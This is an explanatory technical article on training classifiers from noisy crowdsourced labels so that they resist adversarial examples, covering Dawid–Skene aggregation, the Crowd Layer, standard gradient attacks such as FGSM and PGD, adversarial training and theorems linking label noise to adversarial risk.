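# Training classifiers on noisy crowd labels so that they withstand adversarial inputs

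## Crowd labels, worker skill and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from items that are already labelled. Crowdsourcing is a cheap way to get those labels. An organisation posts its items on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and freelance workers label them for small payments. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from roughly 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers.

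Workers differ in skill and attention, so their labels contain errors, and buyers usually ask several workers to label the same item. Learning from crowds (LFC) means training a classifier on these labels without knowing the true ones. Statistical work on the problem dates to the 1970s.

Even when every training label is correct, a small, carefully chosen change to an input can often make a classifier err. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. Research on crowd labels and research on adversarial examples developed separately. In *Adversarial Learning from Crowds*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe their work as the first to combine the two, and the literature that does so is still very small.

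### The task

There are N training items and M workers. Item i has features xᵢ, the numbers the classifier takes as input (pixel values, for instance). It also has a true label tᵢ, one of K classes, which is not available to the learner. If worker j labelled item i, yᵢⱼ is the label they gave. Otherwise yᵢⱼ is blank.

Most entries in a table of workers by items are blank, because paying every worker to label every item would cost too much. In one music-genre dataset that Chen and colleagues used, 44 workers gave 2,946 labels to 700 songs, filling less than a tenth of the 30,800 cells. An item typically has two or three labels.

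From the features and this sparse table the learner must produce a classifier h with parameters θ. The experimenter then scores it on test items whose true labels are known. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that the classifier gets right. For robust accuracy, an attacker may first replace each test input x by any x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget and the norm ‖·‖ₚ fixes how to measure the size of a change. Under the L∞ norm, the usual choice for images, no single feature may move by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel by eight of its 255 brightness steps.

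All of this assumes that a true label exists. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there may not be one in medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis or the judgement of art, where competent people can disagree without any of them being wrong.

### Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model

The oldest way to use crowd labels has two stages. Aggregation combines each item's crowd labels into one estimate of the true label, and ordinary supervised training follows. Majority voting is the simplest form of aggregation:

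t̂ᵢ = argmaxₖ Σⱼ I(yᵢⱼ = k)

Here I(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula picks the class k with the most votes, giving every worker's vote equal weight.

A small example shows what equal votes can cost. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, equally common. Two workers who are right 60% of the time say A, and one who is right 90% of the time says B. Majority voting gives A. Now suppose that the three err independently and that their skills are known. If the true class is A, the probability of seeing exactly these labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it is B, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The classes were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of B is

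0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

and the single skilled worker outweighs the other two. In fact this worker always does. The weight of a vote in the calculation is the logarithm of the odds that the worker is right, about 2.2 for the 90% worker and 0.4 for each of the 60% workers, and it would take six of the weaker workers to outvote the strong one. Over many items labelled by these three people, majority voting would be right 79.2% of the time and the weighted rule 90%.

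Nobody hands the learner the numbers 60% and 90%, however. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates them from the labels alone, and nearly everything since builds on it. Their model gives each worker j a confusion matrix πⱼ with one row per true class and one column per label:

πⱼ(k, l) = P(yᵢⱼ = l | tᵢ = k)

The 60% worker of the example has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. A full matrix can also describe lopsided errors, such as those of a worker who recognises every forest but takes half of all open country for forest as well. Writing d(k) for the share of items that belong to class k, the inferred label distribution of item i is

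q(tᵢ = k) ∝ d(k) ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where the product runs over the workers who labelled the item, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the calculation of the three-worker example in general form.

The difficulty is circular. The matrices would be easy to estimate if the true labels were known, and the true labels would be easy to infer if the matrices were known. Dawid and Skene broke the circle with expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between the two. It commonly starts from the vote shares as a first guess at q. The maximization step (M-step) then treats q as if it were correct and counts errors:

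πⱼ(k, l) = Σᵢ q(tᵢ = k) I(yᵢⱼ = l) / Σᵢ q(tᵢ = k)

d(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(tᵢ = k)

with the sums for πⱼ running over the items that worker j labelled. The expectation step (E-step) puts the new values back into the formula for q, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes. In the example, the first round would favour A. If the third worker agrees with well-supported labels on most other items while the first two often do not, the estimated skills drift apart and the item moves over to B.

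EM finds a local optimum of the likelihood, so its result depends on the starting point. The data also cannot determine which class is which, because swapping the names A and B throughout the solution fits the labels equally well. This is usually resolved by assuming that workers are right more often than wrong. Another problem is the number of parameters, which is on the order of MK². With eight classes, each worker has a matrix of 64 entries, and many workers label only a few dozen items. Simpler models, such as the "one-coin" model, reduce the number of parameters. The one-coin model gives each worker a single probability of being right and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, as in the three-worker example.

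To gauge the practical gain, we can compare error rates that Ibrahim and colleagues reprint for three two-class datasets labeled on Mechanical Turk. The methods selected here include majority voting, Dawid–Skene, KOS and SpectralSVD. KOS passes messages between workers and items. SpectralSVD estimates the true labels from an eigenvector, then uses those estimates to infer each worker's skill.

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene, EM | KOS | SpectralSVD |
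|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (document relevance) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% | 51.95% | 43.03% |
| Bluebird (bird photographs) | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% | 11.11% | 27.77% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% | 39.75% | 49.12% |

Dawid–Skene beats plain voting on all three datasets, though three in ten of its labels on TREC are still wrong. SpectralSVD also accounts for worker skill, but it does worse than voting on all three and is close to chance on RTE. It assumes that every worker has labelled every item, which is rarely true of a real crowd.

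Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, counted how many workers shared the same mistake. On LabelMe, a set of photographs of outdoor scenes, 61.0% of the workers labelled some street as "inside city" and 44.1% labelled open country as forest. On the music dataset, 63.6% mistook metal for rock. If an item misleads two workers in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes. In the extreme case where the two 60% workers always give the same answer, their votes count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of B rises from 0.8 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), about 0.86. The harm is greater when several workers make the same mistake, because multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong label a probability close to 1.

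### Learning the classifier and the workers together

Two-stage methods ignore the features when aggregating labels. Joint methods use both, because a photograph that plainly resembles a thousand coastlines is probably a coastline, whatever its two or three labels are. Raykar and colleagues combined EM with logistic regression in 2010. In 2016, Albarqouni and colleagues combined EM with a convolutional neural network in AggNet, which they used to detect dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue.

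Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, extended the AggNet approach to any number of classes. The change to Dawid–Skene is small on paper. The fixed class share d(k) gives way to the probability p(k | xᵢ; θ) that the network assigns to class k after processing the item itself:

q(tᵢ = k) ∝ p(k | xᵢ; θ) ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The confusion matrices follow from the same counting formula as before. The network trains on q as a soft label, that is, a distribution over classes in place of a single answer, by minimising

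− Σᵢ Σₖ q(tᵢ = k) log p(k | xᵢ; θ)

If the network in the three-worker example gives A a probability of 0.9 based on the image, B's share is 0.144 × 0.1 = 0.0144 and A's is 0.036 × 0.9 = 0.0324, so the probability of B falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Because the network's output now affects its own training target, whether this change corrects an error or introduces one depends on how good the network already is.

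Rodrigues and Pereira also found the procedure awkward to run. Re-estimating the workers' skill after every small batch of items leaves too little evidence about each worker, but waiting until the network has converged requires a full training run for every round. One EM round per pass through the data usually worked, though the best schedule differed between datasets.

Their alternative, the Crowd Layer, does without EM. Let σ be the network's vector of class probabilities. During training an extra layer sits on top of it and produces, for each worker r, a prediction of that worker's label:

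oʳ = softmax(Wʳσ)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Wʳ is worker r's K × K matrix. Backpropagation trains it along with the rest of the network so that oʳ matches the labels the worker gave. Missing labels contribute nothing to the loss. The gradient that reaches σ is a sum over workers of each worker's error signal multiplied by the transpose of that worker's matrix. If a worker habitually labels class 2 items as class 4, a label of 4 from that worker therefore pushes the shared network towards class 2. After training, the layer is removed and σ is the classifier's output.

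Wʳ acts as a confusion matrix, but its entries need not be probabilities, and the second softmax distorts the scale. With two classes, if Wʳ is the identity matrix and the network is completely certain, the predicted probability that the worker agrees with the network is only e/(e + 1), about 0.73. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a tidier version with true confusion matrices and no second softmax.

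Rodrigues and Pereira tried several forms of the layer. One multiplies each class probability by a per-worker weight (VW), another adds a per-worker bias to each class (VB), and a third uses the full matrix (MW). Their results table lists a combination of weights and biases where the text describes biases alone. Forms more complex than the full matrix caused identifiability problems, because the extra parameters can absorb so much that σ is no longer a usable estimate of the true label. For the same reason, they initialize every matrix to the identity, which amounts to assuming at the start that each worker is competent.

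In LabelMe, each training image had about 2.5 labels, and workers were right 69.2% of the time on average. A network trained on majority-voted labels reached a clean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 80.8% for Dawid–Skene labels, 82.7% for the EM method and 83.2% for the Crowd Layer with full matrices. The half-point difference between the EM method and the Crowd Layer is smaller than the variation between runs of either. Training on the true labels gave 90.0%, so label noise still lowered accuracy by about seven points with the best crowd method.

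Chu and colleagues amended the Crowd Layer to deal with shared mistakes. Their method, CoNAL, keeps one matrix for each worker and adds a single matrix common to all of them. A small auxiliary network computes, for each pair of item and worker, a weight ω between 0 and 1, and the predicted label distribution is

ω × (common prediction) + (1 − ω) × (individual prediction)

A penalty keeps the individual matrices from becoming copies of the common one, since the split would then mean nothing.

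### Learning from crowds in 2025 and 2026

Current methods still mostly follow the Crowd Layer pattern, known as forward correction. They take the classifier's prediction, corrupt it with a model of the worker, and compare the result with the label the worker gave. They differ from Crowd Layer in how they model the worker and, in some papers, in how much labelling they require.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply the idea to the fine-tuning of language models and reduce each worker to one learned number βⱼ between 0 and 1:

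P(yᵢⱼ = k) = βⱼ p(k | xᵢ; θ) + (1 − βⱼ)/K

A worker with β = 1 follows the model's prediction, and a worker with β = 0 guesses at random. REALM works even when each item has only one label, so that there is nothing to aggregate. On three text datasets with workers of very uneven quality, it beat the strongest applicable competitor in all 12 configurations, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The competitors included majority voting and Dawid–Skene. The margin may partly reflect the training pools, which contained only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, the situation REALM is designed for. A single number also cannot describe a worker who is reliably wrong. In one of the two-class datasets, workers' agreement with the reference labels went as low as 0.09. With a confusion matrix, such a worker's labels could be reversed and used, but REALM can only ignore them.

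Other researchers model workers in more detail. COINNet, for example, allows for occasional items on which a worker departs from the usual pattern of errors. It performed best in a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues reprint from the paper that introduced it. It reached 87.6% on LabelMe against 82.8% for the Crowd Layer, and 93.7% against 61.4% on a 15-class selection from ImageNet.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical model of exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. It compares the resulting methods with existing ones on six datasets. Crowd-learning methods could improve on majority voting in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, the match between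 a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right, and the methods with the best F1 seemed to be badly calibrated. Poor calibration matters for the EM approach because an overconfident network can outweigh a skilled worker's label. If the network in the three-worker example gave A a probability of 0.99 without good grounds, the probability of B would drop from 0.8 to 0.04.

The remaining line of work aims to reduce the number of crowd labels needed. Yang, Li and Pedrycz (2025), in *Adaptive Deep Learning from Crowds*, choose which items to send to which worker during collection, and report that they could use fewer labels without losing performance. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) presents a method that learns from related tasks with clean labels before it learns from a small crowd-labelled set, so it helps only when such tasks are available.

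These studies score classifiers on unaltered test inputs. Ghiasvand and colleagues mention corrupted or adversarially perturbed inputs once, as an orthogonal problem.

### Adversarial examples and four ways to compute them

For a test item x with true label t, an adversarial example is an input x′ within the budget ε of x for which h(x′; θ) ≠ t. Training computes the gradient of a loss L, which measures how badly the classifier does, and changes the parameters θ to lower L. An attacker also uses a gradient of L, but keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise L.

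**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each feature, the direction in which the loss grows, and the attack moves every feature by the full budget in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear in x, this would be the best possible attack under the L∞ norm, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Thousands of invisible pixel changes can therefore add up to a large effect. The three authors took the success of such a crude step as evidence that neural networks behave too linearly to resist it. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)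 describes how to force a particular wrong class c: the attacker replaces t with c and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** Real losses curve, and one long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it by several short steps, with the total change clipped to the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, notes that this gave better results than the single step. PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the standard test, adds a random starting point inside the permitted region and then repeats

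x′ ← Π(x′ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, t)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any feature that has strayed too far back to the edge of the region. Chen and colleagues ran ten steps of size ε/4, enough to cross the region from one side to the other.

**Carlini–Wagner (CW).** This attack reverses the question. FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for the largest loss, whereas CW looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Let Zₖ(x′) be the score that the network gives class k before the softmax. The attack minimises

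‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(Zₜ(x′) − maxₖ≠ₜ Zₖ(x′), 0)

The function f is positive while the true class has the highest score and zero once another class scores at least as high. The constant c balances the size of the change against the error, and the attacker finds a suitable value by search. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and runs gradient descent on w, at each step subtracting α times the gradient of the objective above with respect to w. CW has no ε of its own, so an experimenter must impose one to compare it with other attacks. Chen and colleagues held all their attacks to the same perturbation scale.

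**Momentum iterative method (MIM).** Dong and colleagues gave the repeated sign step a memory. At each step the attack updates a running direction g, then moves along its sign:

g ← μg + ∇ₓL(θ, x′, t) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x′, t)‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α sign(g)

with the total change again held within ε. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction survives, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists the method as an extension of FGSM. Chen and colleagues explain its appeal: momentum steadies the direction and carries the search past weak local maxima, and the resulting examples transfer better to other models.

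### What the attacker knows

All four rules need the gradient of the loss, which requires access to the network's parameters. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) defines an attack as white-box when the attacker has these parameters, and as black-box when the attacker cannot access them and can often obtain only the model's output.

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters commonly uses one of two methods. One is to query the model many times and refine the change to the input after each answer. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it with any of the gradient rules, and tries them on the target. Chen and colleagues used a transfer attack with a substitute trained on majority-voted labels. Its hidden layer had 32 units, while the target networks had 128. This attacker is fairly well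 informed, since training such a substitute requires data like the target's.

White-box attacks should be stronger than black-box attacks, so it is a warning sign when a black-box attack succeeds more often. A network's gradients can fail to guide a white-box attack to adversarial examples even when such examples lie close to the input. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) adds a query-based attack to its white-box tests for this reason.

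### Dishonest workers are a different threat

Crowdsourcing also has adversaries, who can be confused with those behind adversarial examples. Some workers click at random to collect the fee, and others may poison the dataset by coordinating false labels. Both corrupt the labels before or during training, whereas an attack with adversarial examples alters the features of an input that arrives after training. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of attack label attacks and feature attacks, and they study only feature attacks. Earlier studies by Miao and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues used false labels to attack the aggregation step.

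The kind of label error matters for a defence. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes ordinary crowdsourcing, which it describes as labels from sources of unequal reliability, from malicious classification noise, where an adversary picks the labels to corrupt and may base each choice on what came before.

The Dawid–Skene family handles random clickers well. A random clicker gives label B equally often whatever the true class, so the two rows of the worker's confusion matrix are identical, the worker's factor cancels in q, and the vote has no effect. A coordinated group is harder to handle because it breaks the independence assumption, and if it forms the majority, it can invert the whole solution. Rodrigues and Pereira state that both the Crowd Layer and EM require that random or adversarial workers not make up the vast majority.

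Estimating workers' skill does not protect the trained classifier from small changes to an image's pixels that flip its answer. The word "robust" in a paper's title can mean robust to other problems. In *Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation* by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022), it refers to wrong prior assumptions about workers, overfitted features and extreme workers.

### Adversarial training and the missing true label

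The most effective known defence, in the judgement of Chen and colleagues, is adversarial training: attack the training inputs too, afresh as the network changes, and train on the results. Formally it solves a min-max problem,

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(h(x′ᵢ; θ), tᵢ)

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is to find the attack that maximizes the loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

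Both training and the attack use a loss that depends on the true label tᵢ. Training adjusts the classifier to reward the answer tᵢ, while the attack uses tᵢ to choose the direction in which to perturb the input. With crowd labels, tᵢ is unknown, so neither step can use it.

With two classes, a wrong label reverses the direction of an FGSM step. Let the classes be +1 and −1, let s(x) be the network's score for class +1, and let the loss for a label y be the usual log(1 + exp(−y s(x))). The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is a positive number times −y∇ₓs(x), so an FGSM step is −εy sign(∇ₓs(x)). If the true class is +1 and the label is right, the step lowers the score for +1 and makes the item harder to classify. If the label is wrong, the step moves the input deeper into its true class, and the outer minimisation penalises the network for classifying it correctly there. Ordinary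 training on a wrong label pulls the network towards a mistake at the item itself, while adversarial training pulls it towards a mistake at the point in the surrounding region where it is most clearly right.

One remedy is to aggregate the labels first and treat the result as true. In the three-worker example, majority voting would put A into the objective, which is wrong with probability 0.8, while Dawid–Skene would put in B, which is wrong with probability 0.2 if the estimated skills are correct. Another remedy is to keep the uncertainty and replace the loss with its average over the inferred label distribution, Σₖ q(tᵢ = k) L(h(x′ᵢ; θ), k). A-LFC, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this and re-estimates q during training. The circular dependency that Dawid and Skene had to break then has three parts instead of two, because the attacks depend on the inferred labels, the inferred labels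 depend on the network, and the network trains on the attacks.

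## What theory proves about label noise and adversarial risk

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Theorists call this interpolation. It often reduces accuracy on clean inputs only slightly, and is then called "benign overfitting". But under some conditions, interpolating wrong labels provably increases adversarial risk.

The proofs deal with one label per item. In a crowd-labelled dataset, this is the aggregated label, and η is the share of aggregated labels that are wrong. In this section, m is the number of training items. N, which earlier meant the number of training items, is now a covering number, explained below.

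### How a wrong label becomes an adversarial example

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them truly belong to class A. The training set has 1,000 items, ten of which are mislabeled B. The least harmful classifier that fits every training label answers B at exactly those ten points and A everywhere else. A new input practically never lands on one of the ten points, so clean accuracy is 100%.

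An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01, however, can push any input within that distance of a bad point onto it. Each bad point exposes a stretch of length 0.02, so ten of them at random positions expose about 18% of all inputs. If the training set grows to 10,000 items and 1% of the labels are still wrong, there are 100 bad points, which expose about 87% of inputs even though clean accuracy is still 100%.

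Writing t(x) for the true label of x, the adversarial risk of a classifier f is

R(f) = P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ t(x))

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved the first lower bound on this quantity for noisy interpolation. Their theorem assumes that there are n balls of radius ε/2 which together hold at least a share c₁ of the data, and that each ball holds at least c₂/n. It also assumes that all inputs in a ball have the same true class. Now flip each training label independently with probability η. If

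m ≥ (n / (ηc₂)) log(n/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least c₁.

Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so if f fits one wrong label in the ball, an attacker can move any other point in the ball to one that f misclassifies. The condition on m makes it likely that every ball contains a wrong label. With 100 balls of equal probability mass that together contain all the data, η = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, about 2,500 items are enough, and the adversarial risk is then 1. This holds for any type of classifier that fits the labels, however it was trained.

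Both assumptions are strong. They hold for well-separated round clusters, the example Sanyal and colleagues give. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) see no clear reason why such balls should exist in real data and present evidence against the single-class assumption.

### The bound without those assumptions

Their own theorem replaces the balls with a covering number, the smallest number N of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover a given region. Under the L∞ norm, a ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, so with ε = 0.1, 10 balls cover the interval from 0 to 1 and 100 cover the unit square.

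Let C be any closed and bounded region that holds a share μ(C) of the data, and let N be its covering number. Theorem 2 of Paleka and Sanyal states that if

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. If C contains all the data, this becomes their Corollary 3: for m ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ), the risk is at least 1/4.

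Take N = 100, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.3. The natural logarithm of 4,000 is 8.29, and the threshold is 800 × 8.29 / 0.3, about 22,100 items. With these numbers we can follow the proof:

1. With two classes, one of them holds at least half the data. About 11,000 training items or more should come from it, and it is all but certain that at least 5,500 do.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/200 of that class. There are at most 100 such balls, so together they hold less than half of it, and the remaining balls hold more than half.
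3. Each of the 5,500 items has a probability of at least 0.3/200 = 0.0015 of falling into a given remaining ball and having the wrong label. On average that puts about 8.3 wrong labels in the ball, and the probability that there are none is about e^(−8.29), or 0.00025.
4. Over at most 100 balls, the probability that any of them lacks a wrong label is at most 0.025. Otherwise every input of this class in the remaining balls is open to attack. That is more than half of a class that makes up at least half the data, hence the 1/4.

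The new theorem needs about nine times as many items as the earlier one in this example and guarantees a quarter as much risk. Its advantage is that it applies to any bounded data distribution.

Aggregation raises the threshold by making wrong labels rarer. If three workers each err independently on 30% of items, a majority vote is wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, and the threshold rises only to about 30,700 items. With or without voting, the threshold corresponds to about 6,600 wrong labels, because the condition on m is really a condition on ηm. A larger dataset can therefore contain as many wrong labels after voting as a smaller one did before. For the three-worker crowd of the earlier example, where majority voting leaves 20.8% of labels wrong and the weighted rule leaves 10%, the thresholds are about 31,900 and 66,400 items.

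Voting looks better when the threshold is counted in labels, which are what the buyer pays for. Reaching it takes 22,100 crowd labels with one label per item and about 92,000 with three. A buyer with 30,000 labels is therefore past the threshold when labeling 30,000 items once each, but well short of it when labeling 10,000 items three times each. Below the threshold, the theorem does not establish whether the classifier is safe or vulnerable.

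### Why the bound does not reach real images

Covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension. Covering the cube of all inputs with d features between 0 and 1 takes on the order of (1/ε)^d balls. The handwritten digits of MNIST have 784 pixels, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values. Paleka and Sanyal put the required sample for MNIST at 10^784 with ε = 0.2. It actually takes 5^784 cubes of side 0.2 to cover the space, or about 10^548, but no dataset will reach that size either. Yet networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images with flipped labels already show the effect.

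Real images fill only a small part of the cube, which could in principle close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal tested this on CIFAR-10 measurements. If the data had effective dimension k, the noise needed for a given adversarial risk should be inversely proportional to the k-th power of the budget. A noise rate of 0.7 at a budget of 0.001 and a rate of 0.1 at a budget of 0.004 both gave an adversarial error of about 80%. This implies 4^k ≈ 7, or k ≈ 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

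Dense clusters sometimes reduce the amount of data the theorem requires, because C can be chosen to cover only a cluster. Suppose that a fifth of the data lies in a cube of side ε and the rest is spread over the whole space. The cube has covering number 1 in any dimension, so with η = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, about 490 items guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%. Guaranteeing a higher risk would require a larger region and far more data.

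Proposition 4 shows that no proof can lower the requirement in general. In its example, the inputs are uniformly distributed on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and the adversary has a Euclidean budget below 1/4. Even with 1.01^d training items (about 19 trillion for d = 3,072) and any noise rate below 1, there is very probably an interpolating classifier whose adversarial risk goes to zero as d grows. This is the harmless classifier from the start of this section, which is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled points. Random points in high dimension lie so far apart that hardly any test input is within the adversary's budget of a mislabelled point. A stronger bound therefore needs an assumption about the data or the learner.

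### The learner's inductive bias

A network that fits a wrong label also misclassifies points near it. Every learning method prefers some solutions to others (its inductive bias), and Theorem 7 of Paleka and Sanyal shows by example how much this preference can affect adversarial risk. The inputs lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the attacker may also move them off the line. One family of classifiers can fit a wrong label by making an error at that point alone. The other can fit it only with a T-shaped region of error, whose thin stem meets the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the neighbouring inputs. The two families give nearly the same answers on the line, but with the second, an attacker can get any input under the head misclassified by moving it up into the head.

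The example uses a number of items proportional to 1/η, so the expected number of wrong labels is constant. Every interpolating classifier in the T-shaped family still has an adversarial risk above a fixed value, while some pinpoint classifier has a risk proportional to ε. Paleka and Sanyal offer the construction as an illustration, and how wide the heads are in a real network has to be measured. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a sample size polynomial in the input dimension and the number of hidden units, divided by η, is enough to guarantee a constant adversarial risk. Proving this would bring the theory much closer to the experiments.

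Sanyal and colleagues had earlier compared two kinds of learner on the same noisy data. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the class depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd or even sum. A learner limited to rules of this kind cannot fit the flipped labels, because correct and flipped labels occur in the same interval. Given enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors classifies every input correctly, even under any adversarial budget below 1/4. A learner that builds its classifier from freely chosen intervals can fit every label and still reach perfect clean accuracy. But every classifier of this kind that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1, and with a large enough sample this holds even for a very small budget.

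Another of their results assumes that every training label is correct. For certain two-dimensional data, any straight line that separates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least 0.0005 once the adversary's budget passes some value. A more complex boundary has zero adversarial risk, even at a somewhat larger budget. The lower bound is tiny, but the result proves that correcting every label would not always eliminate adversarial risk.

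*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a case in which the true function is robust, but fitting the noise still makes adversarial risk grow very large while ordinary test error stays low.

### Random flips, chosen flips and errors on rare items

The results so far assume that labels are wrong at random. An adversary who chose the wrong labels would presumably do more harm, and Theorem 5 of Paleka and Sanyal limits how much more. It compares a "poisoner", who inserts ηm wrongly labelled items where they do the most damage, with uniform noise, where T items are drawn at random and each label flips with probability η. If T is of the order of m log m, uniform noise at budget 2ε produces at least half the adversarial risk that the poisoner achieves at budget ε.

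The reasoning resembles that of the previous proof. Each of the poisoner's wrong labels exposes a ball of inputs, and enough random flips will hit most of the balls that matter. The formal version defines "risk" as the share of inputs within reach of a mislabelled item, so it excludes inputs that are exposed only because they lie close to the true boundary between classes.

Paleka and Sanyal describe uniform noise as almost as harmful as poisoning. This is fair in terms of orders of magnitude, but the constants are not small. Suppose a poisoner places 100 wrong labels among 1,000 items and exposes half the data. For δ = 0.05, the formal theorem requires about 30,400 items under uniform noise, with some 3,000 wrong labels, to expose a quarter of the data at twice the budget. For a buyer of crowd labels, the theorem means that ordinary carelessness in a large dataset can do the same kind of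 damage as a small coordinated group.

Other patterns of error do much less harm than uniform noise. Proposition 6 considers data in which half the inputs come from a few common types and half from a long tail of rare ones. Suppose there are 10 common types and a million rare ones, each a short interval on a line, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2. By Theorem 2, every classifier that interpolates about 30,400 items with uniform noise has an adversarial risk of at least 1/8. If all the errors instead fall on the rare types, at a rate of 0.4, the expected number of wrong labels is still about 6,100. But each wrong label can expose at most the interval it lies in to attack, and that interval holds one two-millionth of the data. A classifier that makes exceptions only at the mislabeled points therefore exposes about 0.3% of the data in total.

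Workers plausibly err more often on unusual items, and Paleka and Sanyal found human errors less harmful than uniform flips at the same rate. However, the proposition shows only that a nearly robust interpolator exists, and a learner with the T-shaped bias might not find it.

### Halfspaces that resist both problems

All these lower bounds assume that the classifier fits the wrong labels. A learner that cannot do so may escape them. The best-understood case is the halfspace, a classifier that splits the input space with a flat boundary:

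h(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩)

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn robust halfspaces under uniform label noise.

Their argument starts from an exact description of the attack. Let y be the label, +1 or −1. An attacker with budget γ can lower y⟨w, x⟩ by at most γ‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. For an L∞ budget this is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, and the FGSM step attains it. The attack succeeds exactly when

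y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖\* ≤ γ

so being robust at budget γ is the same as classifying with a margin of more than γ. There is no inner maximisation left to solve.

Minimising the number of margin violations directly is hard, so Montasser and colleagues minimise a convex loss in s = y⟨w, x⟩, with ‖w‖\* at most 1:

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ, and λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ

They set λ close to η so that the effects of wrong and correct labels roughly cancel for items far on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose λ = η = 0.2 and two of ten such items have wrong labels. Each wrong label pulls the boundary the wrong way with strength 1 − λ = 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Each of the eight correct labels pulls it back with strength 0.2, also totaling 1.6. With λ = 0, which gives a scaled version of the common hinge loss, the correct labels would not offset the two wrong ones at all.

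The theorem assumes that some halfspace classifies every input correctly under attacks of size γ. For any τ > 0, the method then finds a halfspace that disagrees with the noisy labels on at most a fraction η + τ of items under attacks of size γ/2. It runs in time polynomial in the dimension, 1/τ, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η). A refinement extends the guarantee to attacks of size cγ for any fixed c < 1.

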